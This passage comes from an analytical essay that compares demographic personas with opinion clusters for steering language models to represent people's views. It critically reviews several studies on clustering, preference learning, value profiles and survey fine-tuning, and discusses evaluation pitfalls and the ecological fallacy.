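The remaining step connects the vectors to a language model. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network, f, that takes a person's 16 numbers and produces a *prefix*, a set of learned input vectors that enters every layer of the language model and acts like an extra word in front of the question. The training objective is

minimise over θ: Σ −log P(Rᵢⱼ | f(uᵢ; θ), Qⱼ)

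where Qⱼ is the wording of question j, Rᵢⱼ is the option that person i chose, P is the probability that the language model gives to this option, and θ stands for the weights of the small network. An option that the model considers 90% likely adds 0.11 to the total, and one that it considers 10% likely adds 2.3. Training changes only θ, while the language model stays frozen. A single small network serves the whole population, so people with similar vectors get similar prefixes.

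To make the model answer as a cluster, the researchers feed the cluster's centre into the same network. The network was trained only on the vectors of individuals, so it processes the centre as it would a real person's vector. To add a new person, the researchers keep the question vectors fixed and fit 16 numbers to a few of the person's answers. Models steered this way predicted individuals' answers much better than the same models with a list of demographic traits in the prompt.

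The method uses no demographic information at any stage. The wording of the questions doesn't affect the clusters either, because each question's vector comes entirely from the answers.

### The six clusters

Pew had also recorded the participants' attributes, so Li and colleagues could see who had ended up in each cluster.

| Cluster | Party lean | Predominant race | Predominant education | A reported opinion |
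| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Republican | White | College | The Democratic Party represents people like them "not at all well" (88%) |
| 1 | Republican | White | College | Allowing more legal immigrants is a top priority (99%) |
| 2 | Democratic | White | Postgraduate | Somewhat confident that international action will significantly reduce the effects of climate change (92%) |
| 3 | Democratic | White | Postgraduate | Too few women hold top business positions (88%) |
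| 4 | Democratic | White | High school | It would be somewhat bad for the country if machines did much of today's human work (77%) |
| 5 | Democratic | Black and Hispanic | High school | Often read a company's privacy policy before agreeing to it (87%) |

Every cluster contains people from many demographic groups. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that we need to define groups by opinion, but it is weak evidence, because six groups chosen at random from the participants would have been demographically mixed too. The clusters do differ in party, race and education, so grouping by opinion partly reproduces the demographic grouping it is meant to replace.

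Cluster 1 leans Republican, yet 98% of its members reportedly regard the prospect of a non-white majority in the US as "a very good thing", and 87% think it is always acceptable for a white person to use the n-word. Li and colleagues report this cluster's answers to nine questions, and the most common answer to each is the first option on the scale. These people may simply tick the first option. The pattern may also come from the calculation. If the first option always has the value 0, as in the example about worrying, then anyone whose vector is close to zero gets a prediction close to the first option on every question. In both cases the cluster would be an artefact of how people answered or how the computer processed their answers, and it would be a mistake to steer a model toward it as though it were an outlook.

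### Observed answers or filled-in answers?

Li and colleagues list each cluster's answers next to those of the "overall population". We can check the population figures against the answers Pew Research Center has published. Two of the questions below appear in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 25 March & Wave 26 April* (2017). The figure on privacy policies comes from a separate Pew report, and the one on the n-word comes from Pew's work on race.

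| Answer | "Overall population" in Li and colleagues | Published by Pew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never attends gun shows | 21% | 76% |
| The ease of getting guns legally contributes "not at all" to gun violence | 0.6% | 13% |
| Never reads privacy policies before agreeing | 2% | 36% |
| It is never acceptable for a white person to use the n-word | 52% | 70% |

Differences in weighting or in the exact sample cannot explain a gap of 55 percentage points, so the figures in the middle column are not the answers that people gave. They are most likely answers that the method predicted for everyone, including people who never saw the question, and then rounded to the nearest option. Li and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

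The cluster figures have the same problem. Pew found that 82% of Americans never take part in online forums about guns, 13% hardly ever do, 4% do sometimes and 1% often. In five of the six clusters the most common answer is not "never", and in cluster 1 it is "often", at 78%. If those were real answers, cluster 1 could hold at most about 2% of the public. But about a fifth of the "overall population" gives the first option as its answer to many unrelated questions. For example, 19% often attend gun shows, 22% always read privacy policies and 20% always accept the n-word from a white person. We would expect this if cluster 1 held about a fifth of the participants and the method predicted the first option for most of them nearly every time.

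The difference affects how we should interpret the clusters. Attendance at gun shows is one of the three questions on which cluster 3 supposedly departs most from the public, with a total variation distance of 0.70. The distance falls to 0.15 if we compare the same cluster figures with Pew's published answers. Filled-in answers also make the members of a cluster look more unanimous than they are. In the toy case, if question 2 had only two options, rounding would assign the first one to both A and B, and a table would show 100% agreement in their cluster on a question that B never answered. The clusters' demographic make-up doesn't have this problem because it comes from recorded attributes.

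### Mixtures, latent variables and written profiles

K-means puts each person in exactly one cluster. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, let people be mixtures of several types. Their method learns from choices between pairs of outputs, such as two summaries of the same text. It borrows a model from the psychologist Coombs, in which each person has an *ideal point* and prefers whichever option is closer to it. PAL learns K typical ideal points, or prototypes, that the whole population shares, and gives each person a set of weights that are at least zero and add up to 1:

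aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₖpₖ

Here aᵢ is person i's ideal point, the p's are the prototypes and the w's are the person's weights. Suppose that only length matters, that one prototype likes answers of 100 words and that another likes 500. Someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 75 + 125 = 200 words, and would prefer an answer of 150 words to one of 400. K-means would have rounded this person to the nearest type. When a new person arrives, PAL keeps the prototypes and learns only the weights. (The real method works in a space with many dimensions, which it also has to learn, and the dimensions don't come with names like "length".)

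A method that learns from choices can only find disagreement that the choices contain. Chen and colleagues point out that existing preference datasets often come from people who judged outputs by a rigid set of rules, which removes much of the natural variety in their judgments. If an algorithm finds a single prototype in such data, the prototype reflects the rules those people followed.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do without types altogether. They start from the *reward model*, a program that developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and then use to train the language model itself. A standard reward model gives each response one score r for all users, and assumes that

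P(response A preferred to response B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If 60% of users like detailed answers and 40% like concise ones, the best model that predicts preferences without distinguishing between users will give every user a 60% chance of preferring detailed answers. A language model trained on those predictions will give everybody detailed answers.

Variational preference learning adds a *latent variable* z, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly and that represents whatever makes this user's preferences different. The score becomes r(A, z). A network called the encoder reads a few of the user's past choices and produces a probability distribution over z. After one or two choices this distribution is still wide, so the system can tell that it knows little about the user and select the next comparison accordingly. Training maximises

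E[log P(choices | z)] − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

The first part is larger when z helps predict the user's choices. The second part penalizes the encoder for moving its estimate q away from a default distribution p that is the same for all users. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

This penalty can prevent personalization. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when there are few choices per user and the reward model is very flexible, training may leave z uninformative and let the reward model ignore it. Everyone then gets the same scores, even though the system still has a variable for individual differences. To counter this, they invent an opposite for each user, who makes the reverse of every choice, and use the mirror-image relation between the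 two to guide the encoder.

These methods all output a list of numbers, whereas *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes each person in words. One language model reads a sample of a person's past ratings and writes a *value profile*, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings. On the paper's four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings.

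Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to group people into clusters. They took 100 profiles at random, measured how well each one predicted every person's known ratings, and looked for the set of two, four or eight profiles that predicted best overall when they assigned each person the best-fitting profile in the set. Each cluster's persona is therefore a text written about one actual participant, whereas Li and colleagues use an average. People can also share a cluster without having rated any of the same items.

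| Method | What it takes in | How it represents a person | How it groups people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix factorisation and K-means | Answers to survey questions | 16 numbers | Each person belongs to the nearest of six centres |
| PAL | Choices between pairs of outputs | Weights on K prototypes | People belong partly to several types |
| Variational preference learning | A few choices by one user | A probability distribution over z | It forms no groups |
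| Value profiles | One person's past ratings | A written description | Each person gets the best-fitting of a few descriptions |

A written profile has a clear advantage over 16 numbers because the person can read it and say if it's wrong. But a description can sound convincing and predict ratings well without naming the values the person actually holds, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to check value labels with people.

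### The argument for opinion clusters

The case for defining perspectives by shared opinions runs roughly as follows:

1. A perspective is a pattern of judgments, so people's judgments are better evidence of it than their attributes.
2. People with the same attributes often judge differently, and people with different attributes often judge alike.
3. An algorithm can find people who answer alike, and knowing someone's cluster helps to predict their other answers.
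4. People who answer alike form a group.
5. Therefore, a model that is supposed to represent the groups in a population should represent its opinion clusters.

Defining a perspective as a pattern of judgments makes the first premise almost automatic, but anyone who agrees with Young that members of a social group share a starting point, not opinions, will reject it. Opinion clusters group people who reach the same opinion from different starting points. Two women might oppose the Illinois sexual assault bill, one because she remembers how often false accusations led to lynchings, and the other because she dislikes any change to the burden of proof. A survey that asks only whether they are for or against the bill records the same answer for both. More questions would distinguish them only if the pollster thought to ask about their reasons.

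Wu and Bodhwani note that researchers need repeated observations to distinguish disagreement between people from change within one person. A cluster built from a single survey may partly reflect that week's news.

Even so, the second premise gives the definition an advantage over demographic personas. A persona for "a Black Democrat" would have to merge William Gray and George Crockett, whereas a method based on their positions could keep them apart. Such a method also avoids the problem of empty cells, because it doesn't sort people by attributes.

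The third premise is empirical, and a modest version of it is plausible. In Li and colleagues' tests, six clusters predicted individuals' answers slightly better than party did. The fourth premise is much more doubtful, and most of the argument's social meaning depends on it. Li and colleagues rely on something like it when they write that their personas allow a more nuanced understanding of the "(latent) social groups" in a population.

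### Why good predictions do not make a group

Opinion clusters could be like clothing sizes, which predict quite well whether a shirt will fit, even though people who wear a medium are not a community. People's measurements form a continuous range, which manufacturers divide into sizes because making a shirt for each customer would be expensive.

Clusters can predict opinions well even in a population with no distinct groups, so good prediction is weak evidence that such groups exist. Suppose the members of a population are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. K-means will cut the line into k equal sections. Predicting each member's position from the centre of their section, rather than the centre of the whole line, removes a share 1 − 1/k² of the squared error. Two clusters remove 75% of it, three remove 89%, four remove 94% and six remove 97%. The error curve also flattens as k grows,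 so someone using the elbow rule would still find a number of clusters to report.

Perfect predictions of individual answers don't determine the groups either. Suppose three people have the vectors P = (0.2, 0.2), Q = (0.2, 0.8) and R = (0.6, 0.2), and the two questions are the same as before, (1, 0) and (0, 1). P is 0.4 from R and 0.6 from Q, so K-means with two clusters puts P with R. Doubling the first number in every person's vector and halving the first number in every question's vector leaves all the inner products, and therefore all the predicted answers, unchanged. But P is now 0.8 from R and still 0.6 from Q, so K-means puts P with Q. The first objective of Li and colleagues has the same value for both sets of vectors. In practice, the training procedure produces one of them for reasons unrelated to which people belong together.

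One could break the tie by choosing the grouping whose centres better predict people's answers, but the result depends on what the pollster chose to ask about. P and R win if there is one question of each kind, while P and Q win if there are three questions like the first for every one like the second.

Wu and Bodhwani conclude that predictive fit is necessary but not sufficient for treating a component inferred by an algorithm as a human constituency. They suggest checking whether the component still appears when researchers resample the data, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds anything to simple descriptors or to a few of the person's earlier answers. These are good tests of whether a cluster is a real pattern of opinion. But in the evenly spread population, a cluster could pass some of them without being a group, because a person's place on the line would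 also help to predict new answers.

A social group also needs relations between people. In Young's terms, an opinion cluster is only an aggregate, because its members have usually never met and don't know that the cluster exists, and other people don't treat them differently for belonging to it. People who discover that they agree may become an association by organising, for instance by founding a party or a campaign. Researchers could look for such relations, for instance by showing members the cluster's description and asking whether they recognise themselves in it, or whether they would accept another member as their spokesperson.

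Treating clusters as groups also means that the number of clusters can affect how much representation people get. If a chatbot answers a political question with one paragraph per cluster, and an analyst splits one cluster in two, the people in it get twice the space even though their opinions haven't changed. Wu and Bodhwani make this point about any equal weighting of components. Weighting the clusters by size removes the distortion, but then each cluster's influence depends only on how many people are in it, not on its status as a group.

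A defender can drop the fourth premise and claim only that a cluster is a compact summary of opinions that often occur together, and that a persona based on it is a convenient way to steer a model toward them. This weaker claim is enough for a developer who wants to predict what a user will like, but it does not support the conclusion that a model should represent clusters because the groups in a population deserve to be heard. Mansbridge's questions about self-representation and past exclusion can't be answered for a cluster whose members don't know they belong to it.

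Outsiders can still run some checks on opinion clusters. An auditor can recruit new people, use a few of their answers to assign them to clusters, and then compare their answers to further questions with the steered model's answers. But this requires access to the vectors, whereas members of a demographic group can object without it.

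## Which definition predicts people's answers better

If knowing someone's group helps predict answers they haven't given yet, that counts in favour of how we drew the groups. Li and colleagues report that steering a model by people's answers improves accuracy by 57% to 77% over the best alternative they tried. Their arithmetic is right, but most of the gain is unrelated to how one defines a perspective.

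They ran their tests on two sizes of GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Falcon-7B-Instruct, small open models from 2021 to 2023 that nobody would choose for this task now. The absolute scores are therefore history. The design is still worth taking apart, because it is the most direct comparison of demographic groups with opinion clusters, and the same difficulties recur in newer work. The score is the share of a person's answers that the model predicts exactly, averaged over people. (It ignores how a group's answers are distributed, so it is a poor measure of representation.)

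### Where the headline gain comes from

The 77% is a relative gain for the smaller GPT-Neo. It predicted 33.82% of answers when the prompt contained five of the person's earlier answers to similar questions, and 59.99% when steered with a vector learned from each person's other answers. The difference is 26 percentage points.

The two methods differ in training as well as in the information they use about the person. Li and colleagues used the survey itself to train the network that turns vectors into steering inputs, but they gave the rival prompts to models with no such training. Those models could barely do the task. GPT-J, given only the question, got 26.5% right, about what random guessing achieves with four options.

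Training on a survey can teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions, which answers are common in the population, and how people differ from one another. Only the last of these bears on whether to define perspectives by attributes or by opinions. To isolate it, one could give the trained model the same average vector for everybody and measure how much accuracy it loses. Li and colleagues don't report that test, but in a similar one they replaced each person's vector with the average vector of people of the same race. The smaller GPT-Neo still scored 53.02%, keeping 19 of the 26 points it had gained, with no information about the person except their race. Across the four models, between 57% and 73% of the gain remained.

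### Six clusters against six parties

A better comparison keeps the trained network fixed and changes only its input vector. For party, the vector is the average over everyone who shares the person's affiliation, which is one of six categories. For clusters, it is the centre of the person's cluster. The first row below shows the best untrained prompt as a baseline, and every other row uses the trained network.

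| How the model represents the person | Groups | GPT-Neo-1.3B | GPT-Neo-2.7B | GPT-J-6B | Falcon-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best untrained prompt | – | 33.82% | 34.32% | 39.34% | 38.40% |
| Race | 7 | 53.02% | 53.35% | 53.25% | 51.14% |
| Party | 6 | 55.16% | 55.66% | 55.64% | 52.87% |
| Opinion clusters | 6 | 55.57% | 55.79% | 55.82% | 54.24% |
| Education and party | 42 | 55.59% | 56.03% | 56.16% | 54.96% |
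| Income and party | 42 | 55.78% | 56.06% | 56.14% | 54.78% |
| Religion and party | 96 | 55.88% | 56.35% | 56.47% | 55.34% |
| Opinion clusters | 10 | 56.65% | 56.93% | 57.13% | 56.72% |
| Opinion clusters | 50 | 58.74% | 59.42% | 59.86% | 59.39% |
| Individual vectors | One each | 59.99% | 60.59% | 61.84% | 60.78% |

All four models predicted answers more accurately from six opinion clusters than from six parties, by 0.13 to 1.37 percentage points. Li and colleagues give the range as 0.23% to 2.59%, again as a relative improvement. They report one figure per model with no margin of error, but a discrepancy between two of their tables hints at how large it might be. Falcon's accuracy with party is 52.87% in one table and 52.54% in the other, and this unexplained difference of 0.33 points is larger than the clusters' advantage in two of the four models.

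Because K-means fits the clusters to the vectors, one would expect them to predict answers much better than political party does. They do only slightly better, which suggests either that party already captures most of what six groups can capture about answers to these questions, or that K-means was optimising something only loosely related to accuracy. The second explanation is plausible too, since rescaling the vectors can change the clusters without changing any predicted answer.

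Race, education and income all give around 53% in the first three models, about two points less than party. Religion also does worse than party, even though it has 16 categories and party has six. So "demographics" did fairly well here mainly because the list included party, which is partly an opinion.

### The number of groups

In Li and colleagues' results with six clusters, all three combinations of attributes that include party outperform the cluster vectors in all four models, by between 0.02 and 1.10 points. This contradicts their claim that cluster vectors also outperform combinations of attributes.

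This result is weak evidence for demographic groups, because the combinations had 42 or 96 cells. Ten clusters predict answers better than the 96 cells of religion and party, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. With roughly equal numbers of groups, 50 clusters beat the better 42-cell combination by 3.0 to 4.4 points. The results support the claim that clusters predict answers better than about the same number of demographic groups, by a small margin at six groups and a moderate one at fifty.

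The number of clusters also affects accuracy. Going from six clusters to 20 raises it by 2.5 to 4.8 points, and going from 20 to 50 adds less than one point. A comparison that uses only six clusters, the number chosen using the elbow rule, therefore understates how well clusters can predict people's answers.

Giving each person their own vector raises accuracy by another 1.2 to 2.0 points over using 50 clusters. Sorting people into 50 clusters therefore keeps most of the information in their vectors.

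### What each definition has to know about a person

I think the difference in how much data the two definitions need matters more than any difference in the table. The researchers needed only one fact about each person to group people by party, but to assign them to clusters they needed each person's answers to other survey questions, probably dozens of them. With six groups, using those answers improved on party by at most 1.37 points.

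The inequality matters most when a model is applied to someone new. Li and colleagues tested this with people whose answers were not used in training. They fitted a vector to a limited number of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest.

| What the model knows about a new person | GPT-Neo-1.3B | GPT-Neo-2.7B | GPT-J-6B | Falcon-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic traits, in an untrained prompt | 33.57% | 33.94% | 32.10% | 38.22% |
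| 1 answer | 40.02% | 40.40% | 41.41% | 39.11% |
| 20 answers | 53.27% | 50.90% | 55.08% | 53.87% |
| 100 answers | 57.74% | 53.29% | 58.75% | 57.83% |

Comparing this table with the earlier one doesn't establish that knowing someone's party, at around 55%, predicts as well as knowing about 20 of their answers. The two tables cover different people and different held-out answers, and the party averages in the earlier one include the vectors of the people whose answers the model is predicting. Li and colleagues don't report trained party vectors for new people, so their results can't be used to work out how many answers predict as well as a given attribute.

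The low scores with one answer probably also have a technical cause. One answer is too little to determine a vector of 16 numbers, so many vectors fit that answer perfectly but give different predictions for other questions. Li and colleagues don't mention any step that pulls a new person's vector toward the population average until more evidence arrives. Variational preference learning does this by penalizing movement away from a shared default. With a similar step, predictions for a person with one known answer should be no worse than predictions made with no information about the person. Judging by the race figures, that would be somewhere near 50%.

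### The same training for every kind of information

Sorensen and colleagues avoided the biggest of these problems when they tested their written value profiles. They fine-tuned the same model, Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, separately for each kind of information. One version received only the question, one also received the person's demographic attributes, one the value profile, and others some of the person's actual answers. They tested every version on people who were not in its training data, and repeated this with five random splits of the people into training and test groups.

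Their measure is *usable information*, which is how much the model's error falls when it learns something about the person:

usable information = average of −log P(actual answer | question) − average of −log P(actual answer | question, person)

Suppose the version that sees only the question gives the actual answer a probability of 50%, and the version that also sees the profile gives it 60%. The error falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the profile supplied 0.18 units of usable information. Both versions had the same training, so the difference excludes what the model learned about surveys and the population in general, which the 77% figure included.

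Four of the six datasets were large enough for confident comparisons. In one of these, the "raters" are abstract values, not people. The other three cover opinions on US politics, ratings of hate speech and ratings of toxic conversations. On hate speech and toxicity, a full list of a person's attributes gave only a small and statistically insignificant gain in usable information. Profiles gave more, and the person's own answers generally gave the most.

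The order changed on political opinions, where the model predicted people's answers better from the list of attributes than from a written profile based, on average, on about half of the person's answers. The data were one wave of OpinionQA, with 77 questions and about 10,000 people, and the eleven attributes included political affiliation. A profile loses some of the information in the answers, so this result doesn't show that attributes predict better than the answers themselves. Using the attributes and the profile together generally worked best, which makes sense only if each contains information that the other lacks.

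Sorensen and colleagues also compared clusters with groups defined by the single most predictive attribute. Two clusters predicted answers better than grouping by country on toxicity, and four clusters did better than grouping by religiosity on hate speech and by ideology on political opinions. Both methods used the same training, and there were no more clusters than attribute groups. However, the model had different information in each case, because a new person's cluster still depended on some of that person's ratings.

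The make-up of the clusters helps explain when attributes are useful. On political opinions, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the clustering algorithm did not use attributes. Every demographic group was spread almost evenly across the toxicity clusters, which differed in things like how much offensive language people tolerate. None of the recorded attributes reflected these differences.

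### When attributes act as name tags

Combining attributes until each group contains only one person would let a model predict very well for people in its training data, but it would learn nothing about demographic groups. A model can end up doing this even if nobody designs it to.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3 8B to predict how particular people rate texts. They combined five datasets, with 2,614 raters and about 147,000 ratings in total, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points.

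When the model predicted ratings of new texts by raters it had seen in training, attributes improved predictions in all five tasks. The raters' identifying numbers improved them much more, and adding attributes to the numbers made no substantial difference. For raters the model had never seen, neither helped noticeably. The numbers couldn't have helped, since the model had learned nothing about new ones. But the attributes should still have helped if the model had learned how age or race relates to ratings.

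Orlikowski and colleagues split the familiar raters into those whose combination of attributes nobody else in the test shared and those with the most common combinations, to find out what the model had learned instead. The gains were largest for the raters with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for those with common ones. The offensiveness data, for example, contain just one Black man in his sixties with a college degree. That description identifies him, so the model can link it to what it learned from his earlier ratings.

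The researchers mention another possible explanation, that people with rare combinations have had experiences that affect their ratings more. This would account for the gains for familiar raters, but it would also have to account for the failure on new raters.

Li and colleagues' combinations are less exposed to this problem. Their 18,339 people fall into 96 groups by religion and party, an average of 191 per group, so most people can't be identified by their group alone. But the same people supplied both the vectors and the test answers, so the results are comparable to those from Orlikowski and colleagues' first test, in which the raters also appeared in the training data.

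This is limited evidence against using demographic groups, because the four attributes did not include party or ideology, and rating the politeness of an email is very different from having a view on immigration. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which attributes improved predictions but identifying each rater made them worse than using the text alone. The success of identifying numbers supports using people's own past answers, which is one premise of opinion clusters, but it doesn't test clusters themselves because each rater is treated separately.

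### When the answers are already in the profile

The results of a recent study, *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), seem to show that a person's attributes add nothing once a model has their answers. *ExpertIVS* simulated 480 respondents to the World Values Survey, 40 from each of 12 countries. It prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as 14 sociological experts, one for demographics and 13 for areas such as religion, migration and economic values. Each expert summarised the respondent's answers in its area, and the combined summaries became the persona. The model then filled in the questionnaire as that person, and a prediction counted as correct if it fell within the same range of the scale as the real answer.

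The model got 90.78% of answers right when the persona included demographics and 90.54% when it didn't. But the summaries in the personas came from the same answers that the model had to reproduce. If a persona already describes someone's religious beliefs, adding their age helps little.

The researchers also ran a closed-book version, in which they removed one area from the persona and asked the model to infer it from the other twelve. Accuracy fell to 57.4%, and removing demographics lowered it further, to 54.8%. So attributes were worth 2.6 points when the answers were missing, about eleven times as much as when they were present. That is also about half of what Wang and colleagues gained by using the experts' summaries instead of a plain list of answers. They conclude that demographics contribute minimally, which fits only the first test. (The attributes included country, which may account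 for much of the 2.6 points.)

A person's tastes may have even less to do with their attributes. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) used ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and similar things. A small neural network summarised 10 to 20 of a person's judgments in four numbers, and a second network used these to predict the person's other judgments. No language model was involved, and both networks were tested only on people who were not in their training data.

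The correlation between predicted and actual ratings of facial attractiveness rose from 0.590 with the population average to 0.622 with 20 ratings. For artworks, the same number of ratings raised it by 0.092, nearly three times as much. For the pleasantness of smells, Higashi found no detectable gain. The four numbers reflected what people liked but not the demographic attributes they reported. If knowing someone's tastes doesn't help us predict their age, knowing their age can't help us much in predicting those tastes.

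In Higashi's results, people's weights on abstract versus figurative art varied continuously, with no gap between the two camps, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population as a whole. A few numbers per person describe this kind of disagreement better than two clusters would. The share on the opposite side was much smaller when different people judged the same artworks, so the 28% figure isn't a fixed fact about art. We don't yet know whether political opinions are distributed this way, since questions about faces and paintings are a poor guide to questions about guns.

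### A demographic method with proper training

Demographic personas have mostly been tested by prompting models that weren't trained on the groups' answers. Finding out how much better they can do requires a model trained on real answers from demographic groups. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built the SubPOP dataset for this purpose in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew's polls, none from the polls in OpinionQA, with the distribution of answers for each of 22 groups, such as people living in the South. Some are groups that Pew defines by ideology, which are "demographic" only in the broad sense that also includes party.

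The method trains the model to reproduce the group's distribution:

minimise over θ: average over questions and groups of Σ p(y) log [p(y) ÷ pθ(y)]

Here p(y) is the share of the group that chose answer y, pθ(y) is the model's probability for that answer, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. If a group splits evenly between two answers, the penalty is 0.51 when the model predicts 90–10 but only 0.02 when it predicts 60–40. Training therefore heavily penalizes predictions that give little probability to an answer many members chose. It requires only the group's answer shares, not each member's answers.

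Suh and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's and the group's distributions of answers on about 500 OpinionQA questions. A model that gives every option the same probability scores 0.178. Two samples of real respondents from the same groups are 0.031 apart, so no method can be expected to do better than that. Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters scored 0.173 without training, using the best of three ways to describe the group, which is hardly better than the uniform guess. Training reduced this to 0.106. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters went from 0.138 to 0.094, which closes about 41% of the gap between the untrained model and real respondents.

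The small trained model did better than the untrained model ten times its size, so training mattered more here than model size. Any study that compares trained clusters with untrained demographic prompts will therefore mostly measure the effect of training. The gains also carried over to the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Llama 3's distance there fell from 0.160 to 0.096.

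These results don't show whether demographic groups predict answers better than opinion clusters. Suh and colleagues didn't test clusters, and their scores are for groups' answers, so they can't be converted into the share of individual answers a model gets right. Wu and Bodhwani point out that predicting individuals accurately doesn't establish that a system covers the disagreement in a population. Covering that disagreement doesn't establish that a system predicts individuals accurately, either. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, simulated 100 raters from value profiles and used them to predict how often two real people would agree about an item. The predictions were positively correlated with actual agreement but explained less than 20% of its variation, partly because each item had only about five real ratings to compare with.

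### What a fair comparison holds equal

The studies differ in so many respects that it helps to set out what each of them kept the same.

| Comparison | Same training for each method? | People new to the model? | Questions or texts new to the model? | What it knew of each person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, party and clusters | Yes | No | No | None beyond party, or the person's other answers |
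| Sorensen and colleagues, political opinions | Yes | Yes | No | None, or at least two answers |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, familiar raters | Yes | No | Yes | Past ratings, through the identifying number |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, new raters | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | None |
| Wang and colleagues, one area removed | No training | Yes | Yes | Answers in twelve other areas |
| Suh and colleagues | Demographic groups only | Scored on groups | Yes | None |

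A fair comparison would start with the same model and train it equally on each representation. It would include a version given no information about the person, since otherwise we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from learning what most people answer. A version with random groups would also be useful, because a method with 50 groups can fit more noise than a method with six.

Researchers should compare demographic groups with opinion clusters using the same number of each, and report results across the full range of group counts instead of at one number chosen by a rule of thumb. They should also report the size of the smallest groups, because 96 clusters could each contain several hundred people while some of 96 demographic cells contain only three.

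The test questions should not be ones used to form the clusters. In Li and colleagues' design, the model had nearly always been given other people's answers to the question it was predicting. That is a reasonable way to test whether it can fill gaps in a survey, but it doesn't show whether a persona would still represent the same people on a new issue, which is what someone who wants to steer a chatbot needs to know.

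Equalising what the model is told about each person is the hardest condition, because demographic attributes can be recorded without asking for any opinions, while assigning someone to an opinion cluster requires some of their answers. But an attribute is also an answer to a question, so one solution is to allow each method the same number of questions, say five. One method uses age, race, education, religion and party, another uses the five opinion questions that best separate the clusters, and a third uses any mixture of the two. All three predict the same answers from the same people. On political surveys, the best five questions would very likely include party. For ratings of offensive language, evidence from Sorensen and colleagues and from Orlikowski and colleagues suggests using nearly all five to ask for examples of what the person finds offensive.

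The differences may well be small, so repeated training runs matter. An advantage of 0.13 points in one run could disappear in the next. Orlikowski and colleagues trained every version 30 times so that they could detect small effects.

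## How demographic labels misrepresent people

Suppose a council wants to close a street to cars, and 100 people live nearby, 50 older and 50 younger. Thirty of the older residents and 20 of the younger ones support the closure. A model has to answer for each resident, given only these figures and their age.

Suppose 30 of 50 older people are in favour of a proposal and 30 of 50 younger people are against it. A language model that answers "in favour" for every older person and "against" for every younger person is wrong about 20 people in each group. Age is still useful, because giving all 100 people the same answer would be wrong about 50 of them. However, no rule that uses only age can be expected to make fewer than 40 mistakes, and each of those mistakes misrepresents someone who disagrees with most of their age group.

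The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of inferring something about an individual from a fact about their group. Since 60% of older residents favour the closure, there is a 60% chance that Margaret does, if all we know about her is that she is 72. It would be a mistake to conclude that she favours it. Persona prompts make this mistake easy because the model has to answer as one older person, and one person usually gives one answer.

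### Three ways to get a group wrong

A model can also misdescribe the groups themselves. Here are three imaginary models that simulate the same 100 residents.

| Who answers | Older people in favour | Younger people in favour | Variation explained by age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The residents | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 4% |
| Model A | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 4% |
| Model B | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0% |
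| Model C | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% |

Model A has the wrong centre for both groups because it swaps their opinions, though it gets the size of the gap and the amount of disagreement right. Model B has too little variation between groups, which is one form of *flattening*. Model C exaggerates the difference between the groups, from 20 percentage points to 100. It also flattens each group internally, since everyone within a group agrees. As in Wu and Bodhwani's invented case, none of these errors shows in the population total, which is 50 in every row.

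The last column is a statistic called eta-squared:

η² = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

We can compute it for the residents by counting "in favour" as 1 and "against" as 0. The older average is 0.6 and the younger average is 0.4, each 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variation between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.01 ÷ 0.25 is 4%. A local newspaper could truthfully report that older people support the closure and younger people oppose it, even though age explains only 4% of the disagreement. A model shows *over-determination* when group membership explains a higher percentage of the variation among its simulated people than among real ones.

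### What a demographic profile does to a model's ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether telling a model about a person's demographics brings its answers closer to those of real people with the same attributes. They used 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how polite emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive Reddit comments were, all on a five-point scale. The study compared their answers with 43,402 ratings by 971 people.

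For each text and group, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the five ratings with the group's actual ratings, once with a demographic profile in the prompt and once without. They scored the similarity with the same kind of measure that Santurkar and colleagues used for OpinionQA, where 1 means the two distributions are identical. The profile's effect is how much this score changes when the profile is added.

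Without a profile, the models generally came closest to White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models, which have learned only to predict text, and on average moved the base models closer to every group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, profiles improved five, left two unchanged and made five worse.

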